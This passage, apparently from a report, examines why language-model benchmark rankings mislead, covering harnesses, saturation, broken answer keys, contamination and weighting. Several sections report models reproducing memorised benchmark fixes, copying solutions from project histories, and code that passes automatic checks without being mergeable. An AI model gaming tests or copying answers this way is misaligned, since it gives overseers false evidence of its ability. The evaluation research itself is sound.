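Using a standard error to describe ability beyond the test assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a larger set. Miller describes that set as hypothetical, infinite and unseen, and critics object that nobody made such a draw. Benchmark authors often use whatever questions are easy to get. According to The Decoder, about 39% of language-model benchmarks rely on such convenience sampling, and 12% use nothing else. For example, if an author takes maths questions from an exam that bans calculators, the numbers will all be easy to work with, and a model's score may not reflect how well it calculates with harder ones. When nobody can say what larger set the questions represent, it is unclear what the standard error refers to.

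Not every claim needs a larger set of questions. NIST points out that an evaluator may care only about accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, in which case the only chance variation to account for is in the model's answers. Wang gives the example of a driving-theory test with public questions, where the only aim is to know those particular answers.

People who do mean something beyond the benchmark still rely on the assumption even if they leave out the error bar, because they are using the tested questions to predict performance on untested ones. A biased choice of questions adds an error that the formula does not include, so the objection is usually a reason to trust a small gap less. On this view, a gap must at least pass a significance test to be good evidence of a difference in wider ability. The gap between 194 and 192 does not pass, and even a gap that does may still reflect the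 choice of questions.

### When the test conditions differ

A significance test can show that a gap between two scores is not luck, but the gap may still come from testing the models under different conditions. Adding more questions would only measure that unfair gap more precisely, not remove it.

The gap between two models' scores can depend on how much the models may reason before they answer. Models reason in writing, and operators can switch this off or limit its length in *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. In *ReasonLab* (2026), switching reasoning on added 12.7 points to GPT-5.4's score on multiple-choice questions but only 2.1 points to Claude Sonnet 4's, so this setting moved the gap between them by more than 10 points. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens made much less difference, at most 2.1 points, partly because the models left most of their allowance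 unused.

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that the highest reasoning effort setting made DeepSeek V4 Pro less accurate on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and GPT-5.2 less accurate on a coding test. The token limit can also change which model scores highest. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) tested four fairly small models at seven limits between 64 and 4,096 tokens, and the leader changed with the limit on all three benchmarks. The strongest systems usually get far larger limits, so their ranking may be less sensitive to the exact limit.

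The number of attempts matters at least as much. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The single-attempt score might suit a programmer who will look at one answer, the at-least-once score a team that can check several, and the all-five score a company that needs the same result every day. Comparing one model's best of five with another's single attempt would not show which model is better.

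On longer tasks the model works as an *agent*, taking a series of steps and using tools such as a search function or a command line. The software that gives it instructions, tools and a record of its earlier steps is called a *harness* or scaffold. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. Adding a single search tool to the harness reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5.

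Some of these effects may be smaller than they look, because most such studies run each combination only once. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and also repeated runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically altered the result on 13% of the tasks, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed, while changing the model altered 26%. The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks in every harness. Liu and Han also calculate that running each harness once on 445 tasks gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points, and some published gains from harnesses are smaller than that.

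Liu and Han did find large effects for particular pairings of model and harness. One Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in a harness called OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. A DeepSeek model scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in one of the others, though only on the 45 hardest tasks. A token limit probably explains part of the Qwen result. When a response reached the maximum length, OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed.

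A model's rank can change with the harness it is tested in. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on whether they followed a bank's rules of conduct. One model came first, at 93.6%, in a harness that included a reviewer, and last, at 82.1%, in a harness where it had to search for the rules. With 156 cases per test, the error ranges of models ranked next to each other overlapped, so the exact ranks are uncertain. But the gap between that model's two scores was larger than chance would explain.

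The computers that run a test can also affect its scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the Claude model, harness and command-line tasks the same and changed only the limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. At first, looser limits only prevented crashes, mostly on tasks the model would have failed anyway. Above about three times the recommended resources, the model could solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before, such as by installing large software packages. On SWE-bench the effect was only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points on such tests unless the conditions are known to match.

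A leaderboard may rank combinations of model and harness reliably but rank the models themselves poorly, since a harness can suit one model better than another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated the reliability of both kinds of ranking on 22 benchmarks. It defined reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. For fixed combinations of model and harness, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. For models alone, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because many of the benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses.

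Adding tasks does little about this. Suppose the fit between model and harness causes as much variation as the models' own abilities do. With two harnesses, the measure can't exceed 1 / (1 + ½), or 0.67, however many tasks the test contains. With eight harnesses, the limit is 0.89. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even unlimited similar tasks would raise the measure for models by no more than about 0.10 on any of the benchmarks. An evaluator who wants to rank models may therefore do better to spend the money running them in more harnesses.

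## When a benchmark can no longer separate the best models

Matching test conditions helps only if the questions are hard enough for the models being tested. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 98.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems on which the best models score about 99%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions by academic experts, it scored 11.2%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%. The MATH-500 scores do not reveal a gap that large. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compiled these scores from published sources and found that the developers of the four leading models it surveyed no longer reported results on MATH-500 or MMLU.

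### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* when the top models' scores are both too close to tell apart statistically and near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are too close to tell apart but not near the ceiling, the benchmark has *stagnated*.

LiveBench, whose questions are regularly replaced, is an example of stagnation. Its top five models scored within 1.1 points of each other, but at only about 79%. The cause might be a weakness the models share, noisy scoring, or some faulty questions. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives, as Akhtar and colleagues say happened with the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

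The definition of saturation does not depend on human performance, because two models can both outscore people and still be easy to rank. Saturation is not always a bad sign. If the questions are sound and cover a skill well, it means the leading models have mastered that skill.

### Measuring how crowded the top is

To compare benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues calculate an index between 0 and 1. They take the highest score, s₁, and the fifth highest, s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error:

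R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5]

This is the usual standard error of a difference, except that the number of questions, n, has been replaced by its square root, which they call the effective test size. The index is then

S = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models have identical scores (R is 0), and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. A value of 0.9 or more counts as very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, and below 0.01 as very low.

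Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth best scores 89%. With the square root of 1,000, or 31.6, as the sample size, the standard error of the 3-point gap is 7.4 points. R is then 0.41 and the index is 0.85, which counts as high. The result depends heavily on the exponent.

| Exponent of n | Effective size | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Saturation |
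|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 41.4 points | 0.07 | 0.995 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 31.6 | 7.4 points | 0.41 | 0.85 | High |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 2.29 | 0.005 | Very low |

With the full 1,000 questions, the gap is 2.3 standard errors, enough to pass the usual significance test. The index shows high saturation even though the benchmark can probably separate its first model from its fifth. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the question count because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full counts the largest would hardly ever look saturated.

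Using the full number of questions would create a different problem. If five models were equally good, luck would still spread out their scores, and the gap between the top and bottom scores would average about 1.65 standard errors of the difference. That gap gives an index of about 0.07, which means low saturation, even though the test cannot separate the models at all. On MATH-500, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, a difference of only five questions. The published index is 0.92, but it would be 0.14 with all 500 questions.

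Akhtar and colleagues checked how much these choices affect their results. When they changed the exponent from 0.5 to 1, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label. When they compared the top three models instead of the top five, 48% did. Most of the label changes in these checks were to a neighbouring label. The index is therefore better for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated.

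The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. Since the true ceiling is rarely known, Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in its place, so the best model is at that ceiling by definition. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, higher than MATH-500's, even though the best models on LiveBench still miss a fifth of the marks.

### What 60 benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues began with 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers had published about their models since 2022. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards, then added others to cover more languages and formats. Of the final 60, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. A larger exponent would lower the index for every benchmark with any gap between the top models' scores,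 which would reduce the count of 29.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, with 55% of those more than five years old showing high or very high saturation, compared with 43% of those released in the past two years. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. They suggest this is because developers gradually tune their models to familiar tests. But older tests were also written for weaker models, so scores would bunch near the top even without tuning.

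Test size was the other consistent predictor, with larger tests less saturated. More questions reduce chance error, but part of this result comes from the index's formula, which would produce some link with size even if large tests were no better at separating models than small ones. For example, if the first and fifth models score 92% and 89%, the index is 0.95 for a test of 100 questions and 0.59 for one of 10,000.

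Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Several, including BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, still separated the top models after years of use. This evidence is only suggestive, because the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average. Age also explained why multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones. Saturation did not clearly differ between multiple-choice benchmarks and those that required models to write their own answers.

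Many developers keep their test questions secret, hoping the benchmark will last longer. The study found no advantage for private tests and advises against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study is weak evidence that secrecy is useless. Even if all four had been unsaturated, the result could have been luck, because about half of the benchmarks were saturated and four picked at random would have a 7% chance of all being unsaturated.

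### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in a test's answer key lower the score that a fully correct model would get, so a score above that level is suspicious. If 50 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions have a wrong answer marked as correct, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 97% must have chosen the marked wrong answer on at least 20 of those 50 questions. It may have made the same mistakes as the test's author, or it may have seen the key during training.

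Faulty questions can reverse a ranking. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 950. A model that answers only 935 of the 950 sound questions correctly, but reproduces the key's wrong answers to 25 of the faulty ones, scores 960.

MMLU's error rate of 6.5% is low compared with those of two popular programming benchmarks, where the answer key is a set of automatic checks that the model's code has to pass. OpenAI tried to remove bad problems from one of them, SWE-bench Verified, before releasing it in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

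OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review in February 2026. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 49 problems, the checks required details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so working code failed if it used another name. In another 26, the checks tested features missing from the description, often because the original programmer had fixed several bugs at once and the description covered only one.

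The 59.4% applies to problems that were difficult for o3, so it overstates the error rate of the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full 500. If all 82 are impossible without the hidden requirements, a model that can't guess or recall those requirements will score at most 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the slowdown near the top was probably due in part to the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, apparently with help from information in its training data.

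OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15 to 24%.

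Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks was lax checks that let incomplete solutions pass. The other tasks they judged broken make up about 25% of the benchmark. If those were all impossible, no model could honestly score above about 75%, yet the best model had reached 80.3%. Perhaps some were only difficult, and the independent audit's range would allow scores of 76 to 85%. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. Near 80%, an extra point could come from better programming, a lucky guess about a hidden requirement or a copied answer.

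### How long harder tests last

The usual remedy for saturation is a harder benchmark. One that worked well was GPQA, a graduate-level science test that includes the GPQA Diamond set. Experts in several sciences wrote its questions and tried to answer each other's, at a cost of about $100,000. GPT-4 scored 38.8% in 2023. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, dates GPQA's saturation to the winter of 2025, about two years after its release, in the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* By August 2026, the best score that Agarwal and Jain found on the Diamond set was 94.1%.

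Other tests have lasted less time. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of a very long text, when no earlier model had reached 40%.

Humanity's Last Exam still leaves room for higher scores. It has 2,500 questions with short, checkable answers that are hard to find online. When Akhtar and colleagues examined it, 11.4 points separated the first model from the fifth, and its index was only 0.22. The top scores have since moved closer together. In a ranking from before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. With 2,500 questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so these results do not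 show which model was better, even though both missed nearly half the questions.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to improve the marking as well as increase the difficulty. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects helped write the 150 tasks in the first version, released in June 2026. A solution fails if it breaks any rule a maintainer would insist on before accepting the code. Cognition reports that FrontierCode wrongly accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, compared with 80.3% and 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro.

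Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the company's comparison. The difference between that score and the 29.3% does not measure progress, because the two come from different versions of the benchmark. The best model still scores well below the maximum on the new version.

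Tasks that can be marked carefully take a long time to make. Each task in the first FrontierCode took about 40 hours, so 150 tasks took around 6,000 hours. One person would need about 20 years to make a thousand tasks of the same quality, which is roughly the number Miller recommends for detecting a three-point gap. Developers therefore write fewer questions as the questions get harder, and chance error grows. The main FrontierCode set has 100 tasks, and a score near 30% on a set that size can have a standard error of up to 4.6 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that Cognition averages five attempts at each task, but this cannot make up for the small number of tasks.

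Tests take longer to run, too. The Information reports that researchers at a machine-learning conference in July 2026 described models that work on one task for hours or days, which makes testing them take just as long. Noam Brown of OpenAI expected that models would soon be able to work for weeks or indefinitely.

Epoch AI argues that the old design for reasoning benchmarks no longer works. The tasks in these benchmarks used only text, took experts a few hours at most, had answers that were easy to mark and were within the ability of the best people. Epoch AI proposes giving up at least one of these features. For example, its staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instructions and asked in which step each part was first used. The best models got about 40% right, though the task seems to take people less than half an hour. Another option is to score models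 by how much faster they can make a program, because that score has no obvious maximum.

### Showing what a model cannot do

Developers also use benchmarks to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. They pick a task easier than the dangerous activity and test whether the model can do it. If the model fails despite a serious effort to help it succeed, it probably cannot do the dangerous activity either. If it passes, the test no longer rules out the danger, and the developer needs a harder task that the model still fails.

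In early 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, argued that this was becoming too expensive to keep up. Anthropic had used tests to show that its earlier models were below a safety threshold called ASL-4. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher there, and they said no. Outsiders may reasonably hesitate to rely on a company's survey of its own staff.

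The researcher estimated the cost of extending METR's set of tasks, which was also running out of tasks that the best models failed. Having two people each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. The researcher put this at over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. That assumes specialists are paid more than $300 an hour, and at $100 an hour the total would be $320,000. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because building a benchmark also takes time, and models may learn to do its tasks before it is finished. The researcher predicted that by mid-2027 no benchmark made in 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the strongest models.

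Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski are more optimistic. They accept that costs are rising but argue that the value of good measurements is rising too, and Burnham suggests comparing the cost with AI companies' revenue. A million dollars is a small sum for a company that sells a leading model. To save time, they recommend releasing a few sample tasks early and abandoning the project if models solve them. AI can also help build the tests, and Adamczewski guesses that it doubles his speed. Burnham adds that even a benchmark that models solve on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of their ability with a definite result.

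Adamczewski's own benchmark, MirrorCode, supports both sides. A model gets a program's documentation and a working copy whose code it cannot read, and it has to write a program that behaves identically. The difficulty is easy to raise, since the original can be anything from a tiny utility to a system with millions of lines of code. Adamczewski intended the benchmark to be very hard, but models could solve many of the early tasks before its release. The hardest task they had definitely solved was reproducing a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guesses would take an experienced programmer several weeks. They had not finished the largest programs, of around 100,000 lines.

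These replies are stronger on ranking models than on ruling out danger. Burnham says a useful task can become a benchmark if a model still fails at it after someone has spent half a day trying to make it succeed. Such tasks are probably easy to find, but most wouldn't help a safety team. A model that cannot match furniture parts to instructions might still be able to plan a cyberattack. A failure can inform a safety decision only if the model would need to master that task before it could do serious harm, and fewer tasks meet that condition.

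The METR researcher considered other evidence, such as experiments on how much AI helps people with a dangerous task, expert forecasts, and reviews by outside auditors with access to company information. Experiments can take months, forecasters may know too little about the newest models, and the public would have to trust the auditors. The researcher also pointed out that the search for reassuring evidence assumes that the models are still safe. If they become dangerous, an accurate test will show it, and spending more money won't produce a test that honestly rules the danger out.

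Even a clear failure is evidence of a model's upper limit only under the conditions of the test. Adamczewski's best guess was that models could complete the 100,000-line programs if he let them write more, so they may have failed because of his budget rather than their ability. As running a model gets cheaper, users may be able to afford attempts that the evaluator could not. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) adds that a model might improve with practice after its release, in which case a test before release would not show the most it could later do. Epoch AI looks for this ability by having models play a long strategy board game repeatedly. As of August 2026, the models had shown little or no improvement from one game to the next.

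## Whether a higher score means more of the ability being tested

A test with fair conditions and plenty of hard questions may still measure something other than what its name suggests. A model could lead a reasoning test because it reasons better, because it knows more facts or because it has seen the answers before. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability its authors say it measures.

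*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately.

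To get from "model A outscored model B" to "A has more of the ability", an evaluator must rule out luck and unequal conditions, and must also assume that:

1. the questions are a fair sample of the ability,
2. neither model has seen the questions or their answers,
3. neither developer trained its model narrowly on this kind of question, and
4. the marking rewards what matters.

A ranking can still be reliable when these assumptions are broken, provided that both models benefit equally. It becomes unreliable when one model benefits more than the other, and a reader usually can't tell from the scores whether that has happened.

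### What the questions sample

SWE-bench Verified covers only part of software engineering. According to Epoch AI, its 500 tasks are all bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. A high score is good evidence that a system can repair well-known Python code, but a claim that it can also design new software needs a further argument that the two kinds of work take the same abilities.

Sometimes a benchmark's questions test a different ability from the one it is meant to measure. Developers use the BBQ benchmark to measure social bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct option is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but an unbiased model that reasons carelessly might choose him too.

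Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for this problem by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the two rankings of the models. The accuracy ranking from BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with rankings from reasoning tests than with those from other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% range 0.07 to 0.23). A model that outscores another on BBQ may therefore just be better at reasoning. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

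A second bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, was more closely related to knowledge. The model uses details such as race, gender and education to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, and it is penalised if its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may therefore score worse.

A test's format can affect how models rank more than its subject does. Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests), some multiple-choice and some with written answers. A shared format predicted agreement between two tests' rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. One multiple-choice refusal test ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the refusal tests with written answers.

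### Answers from memory

Developers train language models on text from the internet, which includes many benchmarks and their solutions. Evaluators call this overlap *contamination*. SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to it because its tasks and the corrected code both come from public projects.

OpenAI tested how much of the benchmark three models had memorized: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, it gave a fourth model, GPT-5, the description, the correct solution and the automatic checks. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get details from the model being tested. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, and for the worst cases another judge confirmed that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

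All three models had memorized at least some tasks. After seeing a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original programmer's fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix from only a task's identification number.

One of the benchmark's faulty tasks required a setting called edit_only, which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting's name and roughly which version of the project had introduced it.

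OpenAI published examples of remembered tasks but no count for each model, so nobody can use its results to correct the scores. Such a correction could change the ranking. Suppose model A solves 400 of the 500 tasks, 30 of them only from memory, and model B solves 385, 5 only from memory. A leads by 80% to 77%, but without memory B would lead by 76% to 74%.

The most direct check is to give models new questions of the same kind and see whether their scores drop. If they do, the models may have memorized answers to the old questions, or the new questions may be harder. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* makes a similar comparison between the public and private questions in a test of factual knowledge. Across 86 models in October 2026, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions. Contamination therefore doesn't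 appear to have raised scores on the public set overall, but an average over 86 models could hide a few that benefited. The firm had also just removed questions that had become too easy, some of which may have been easy because models had seen the answers.

### Training toward the test

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still train a model too narrowly. Much recent training uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If a program does the scoring, the model may improve most at the parts of a job that a program can check. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) relates such problems to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

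METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an experiment that fits this account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, without seeing the tests that the projects' programmers had written to check their own solutions. It passed those tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then examined 15 attempts by hand and found none ready for the projects to use.

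Four of the 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish one of these four, about a third of the time the original programmers took to do a whole task. The faults were about as common in the attempts that failed, so passing was little evidence of quality in other respects, though four attempts is a very small sample.

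METR suspects that training on automatic scores contributes to this pattern, but its experiment didn't compare models trained in different ways, so it can't confirm this. The two projects have unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic harness. Clearer instructions might have fixed some of the faults.

Uneven progress is another possible sign of narrow training. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the firm's coding tests, Astra scored higher than Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (56%, up from 37%) but lower on DeepSWE (68%, down from 72%). It also did worse on GDPval-AA, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, where it took 24 turns per task compared with Sol's 45. Taking fewer turns, rather than narrow training, may explain that drop. Outsiders who don't know how a company trained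 its model can rarely tell which explanation is right.

### What automatic marking misses

METR later ran a larger and better-controlled study of marking, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 solutions that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They decided whether they would accept each one, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

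The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions. The projects had already accepted all of these, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic checks. The standard error was 2.7 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

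The models lost different shares of their marks, which changed the ranking. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had almost the same number of solutions that passed the automatic checks, 61 and 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's code was noticeably better than Opus 4's, but it had only 63 passing solutions, so the automatic score reflected little of the improvement.

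METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments from a maintainer. The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

### How a penalty for guessing changes the order

The marking scheme can reverse a ranking even when nobody disputes which answers are right. AA-Omniscience asks factual questions, and a model may decline to answer. Its *net score* adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, as a percentage of all the questions. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. If a is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, then

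net score = a − h(1 − a)

When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience*, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. But Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%, which gave them net scores of about 0 and −10.

In the autumn 2026 results, a different model leads on each measure. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, compared with 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

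Applying the formula to these figures and Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% shows that, out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 68 right and 22 wrong, and leaves 10 unanswered or only partly answered. Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong, and leaves 36 unanswered or only partly answered. Which model is better depends on how many points are deducted for a wrong answer.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
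|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 2 | 24 | 49 |

Carbon overtakes Fable 5.1 when the penalty for a wrong answer is a little over half a point. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for this test, enough that neither Fable 5.1's lead on accuracy nor Carbon's on net score is likely to be luck. A larger test would not settle which model is better, because that depends on how heavily errors should be penalized. Someone playing a quiz with no penalties should prefer Fable 5.1, while a lawyer who would have to trace and correct every false citation should probably prefer Carbon.

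A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%.

A model's tendency to guess can also change much more between versions than its knowledge does. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its accuracy was only 4 points higher.

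### Different weights, different winners

Even with a perfect test of each ability, the overall ranking might depend on how the abilities are weighted. Suppose model A scores 90 in coding and 70 in maths, and model B scores 75 and 88. With equal weights, A averages 80 and B 81.5. If coding counts for 60%, A has 82 and B has 80.2. A leads whenever coding counts for more than about 55%.

Equal weights favour B only because its 18-point lead in maths is larger than A's 15-point lead in coding. With a few more hard questions in the coding test, A might win under equal weights too, so equal weights aren't neutral.

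Something similar happened to a widely quoted ranking in September 2026. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on several tests. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 led the index, with GPT-6 Astra second. It then replaced two tests that made up 15% of the total, and Astra had the highest score on both replacements. By 9 September the two models were tied at 53.

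Over the same few days, Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 4 points to 6. The two had performed about equally well before either revision, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Astra gained partly because the weight of GDPval-AA, the test on which it did worse than Sol, fell from 20% of the index in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) to 10% in September.

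Artificial Analysis revised the index for sensible reasons. It wanted harder and more realistic tasks, and it raised the share of the index that uses private questions or answers to 45% to make it harder for developers to game. But those aims don't determine how much coding should count compared with office work. Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, and Astra did better on Terminal-Bench, so a buyer who knows what work they need done can learn more from the separate results than from the tie.

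### Profiles instead of a single score

Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, propose describing each model by a profile of abilities. They wrote 18 rubrics, each defining levels of one demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A language model can apply the rubrics. *Scales++* (2025), which uses 16 of these demands, had GPT-4o rate every question from 0 to 5 on each.

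A physics problem might rate 4 for scientific knowledge, 3 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds. A model's successes and failures on many such questions give its level on each scale. For example, if a model nearly always succeeds at level 2 of quantitative reasoning, succeeds half the time at level 3 and rarely succeeds at level 4, its level is about 3. Unlike an IQ, this level is based on the demands of the tasks rather than on rank, so it would not change if every other model improved.

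The ratings can also show that a benchmark is poorly designed. If the questions in a test meant to measure reasoning have high ratings for specialist knowledge, the test measures both abilities. If every question is rated 2 for reasoning, the test can't distinguish a model at level 4 from one at level 5.

Profiles are meant to predict results on individual questions, which average scores predict badly. Zhou and colleagues use the demand ratings, plus a rating of how hard a question's answer is to guess, to build a separate program that predicts whether a model will succeed on a particular question. They report that it predicts well on unseen questions, including those from new tasks and benchmarks.

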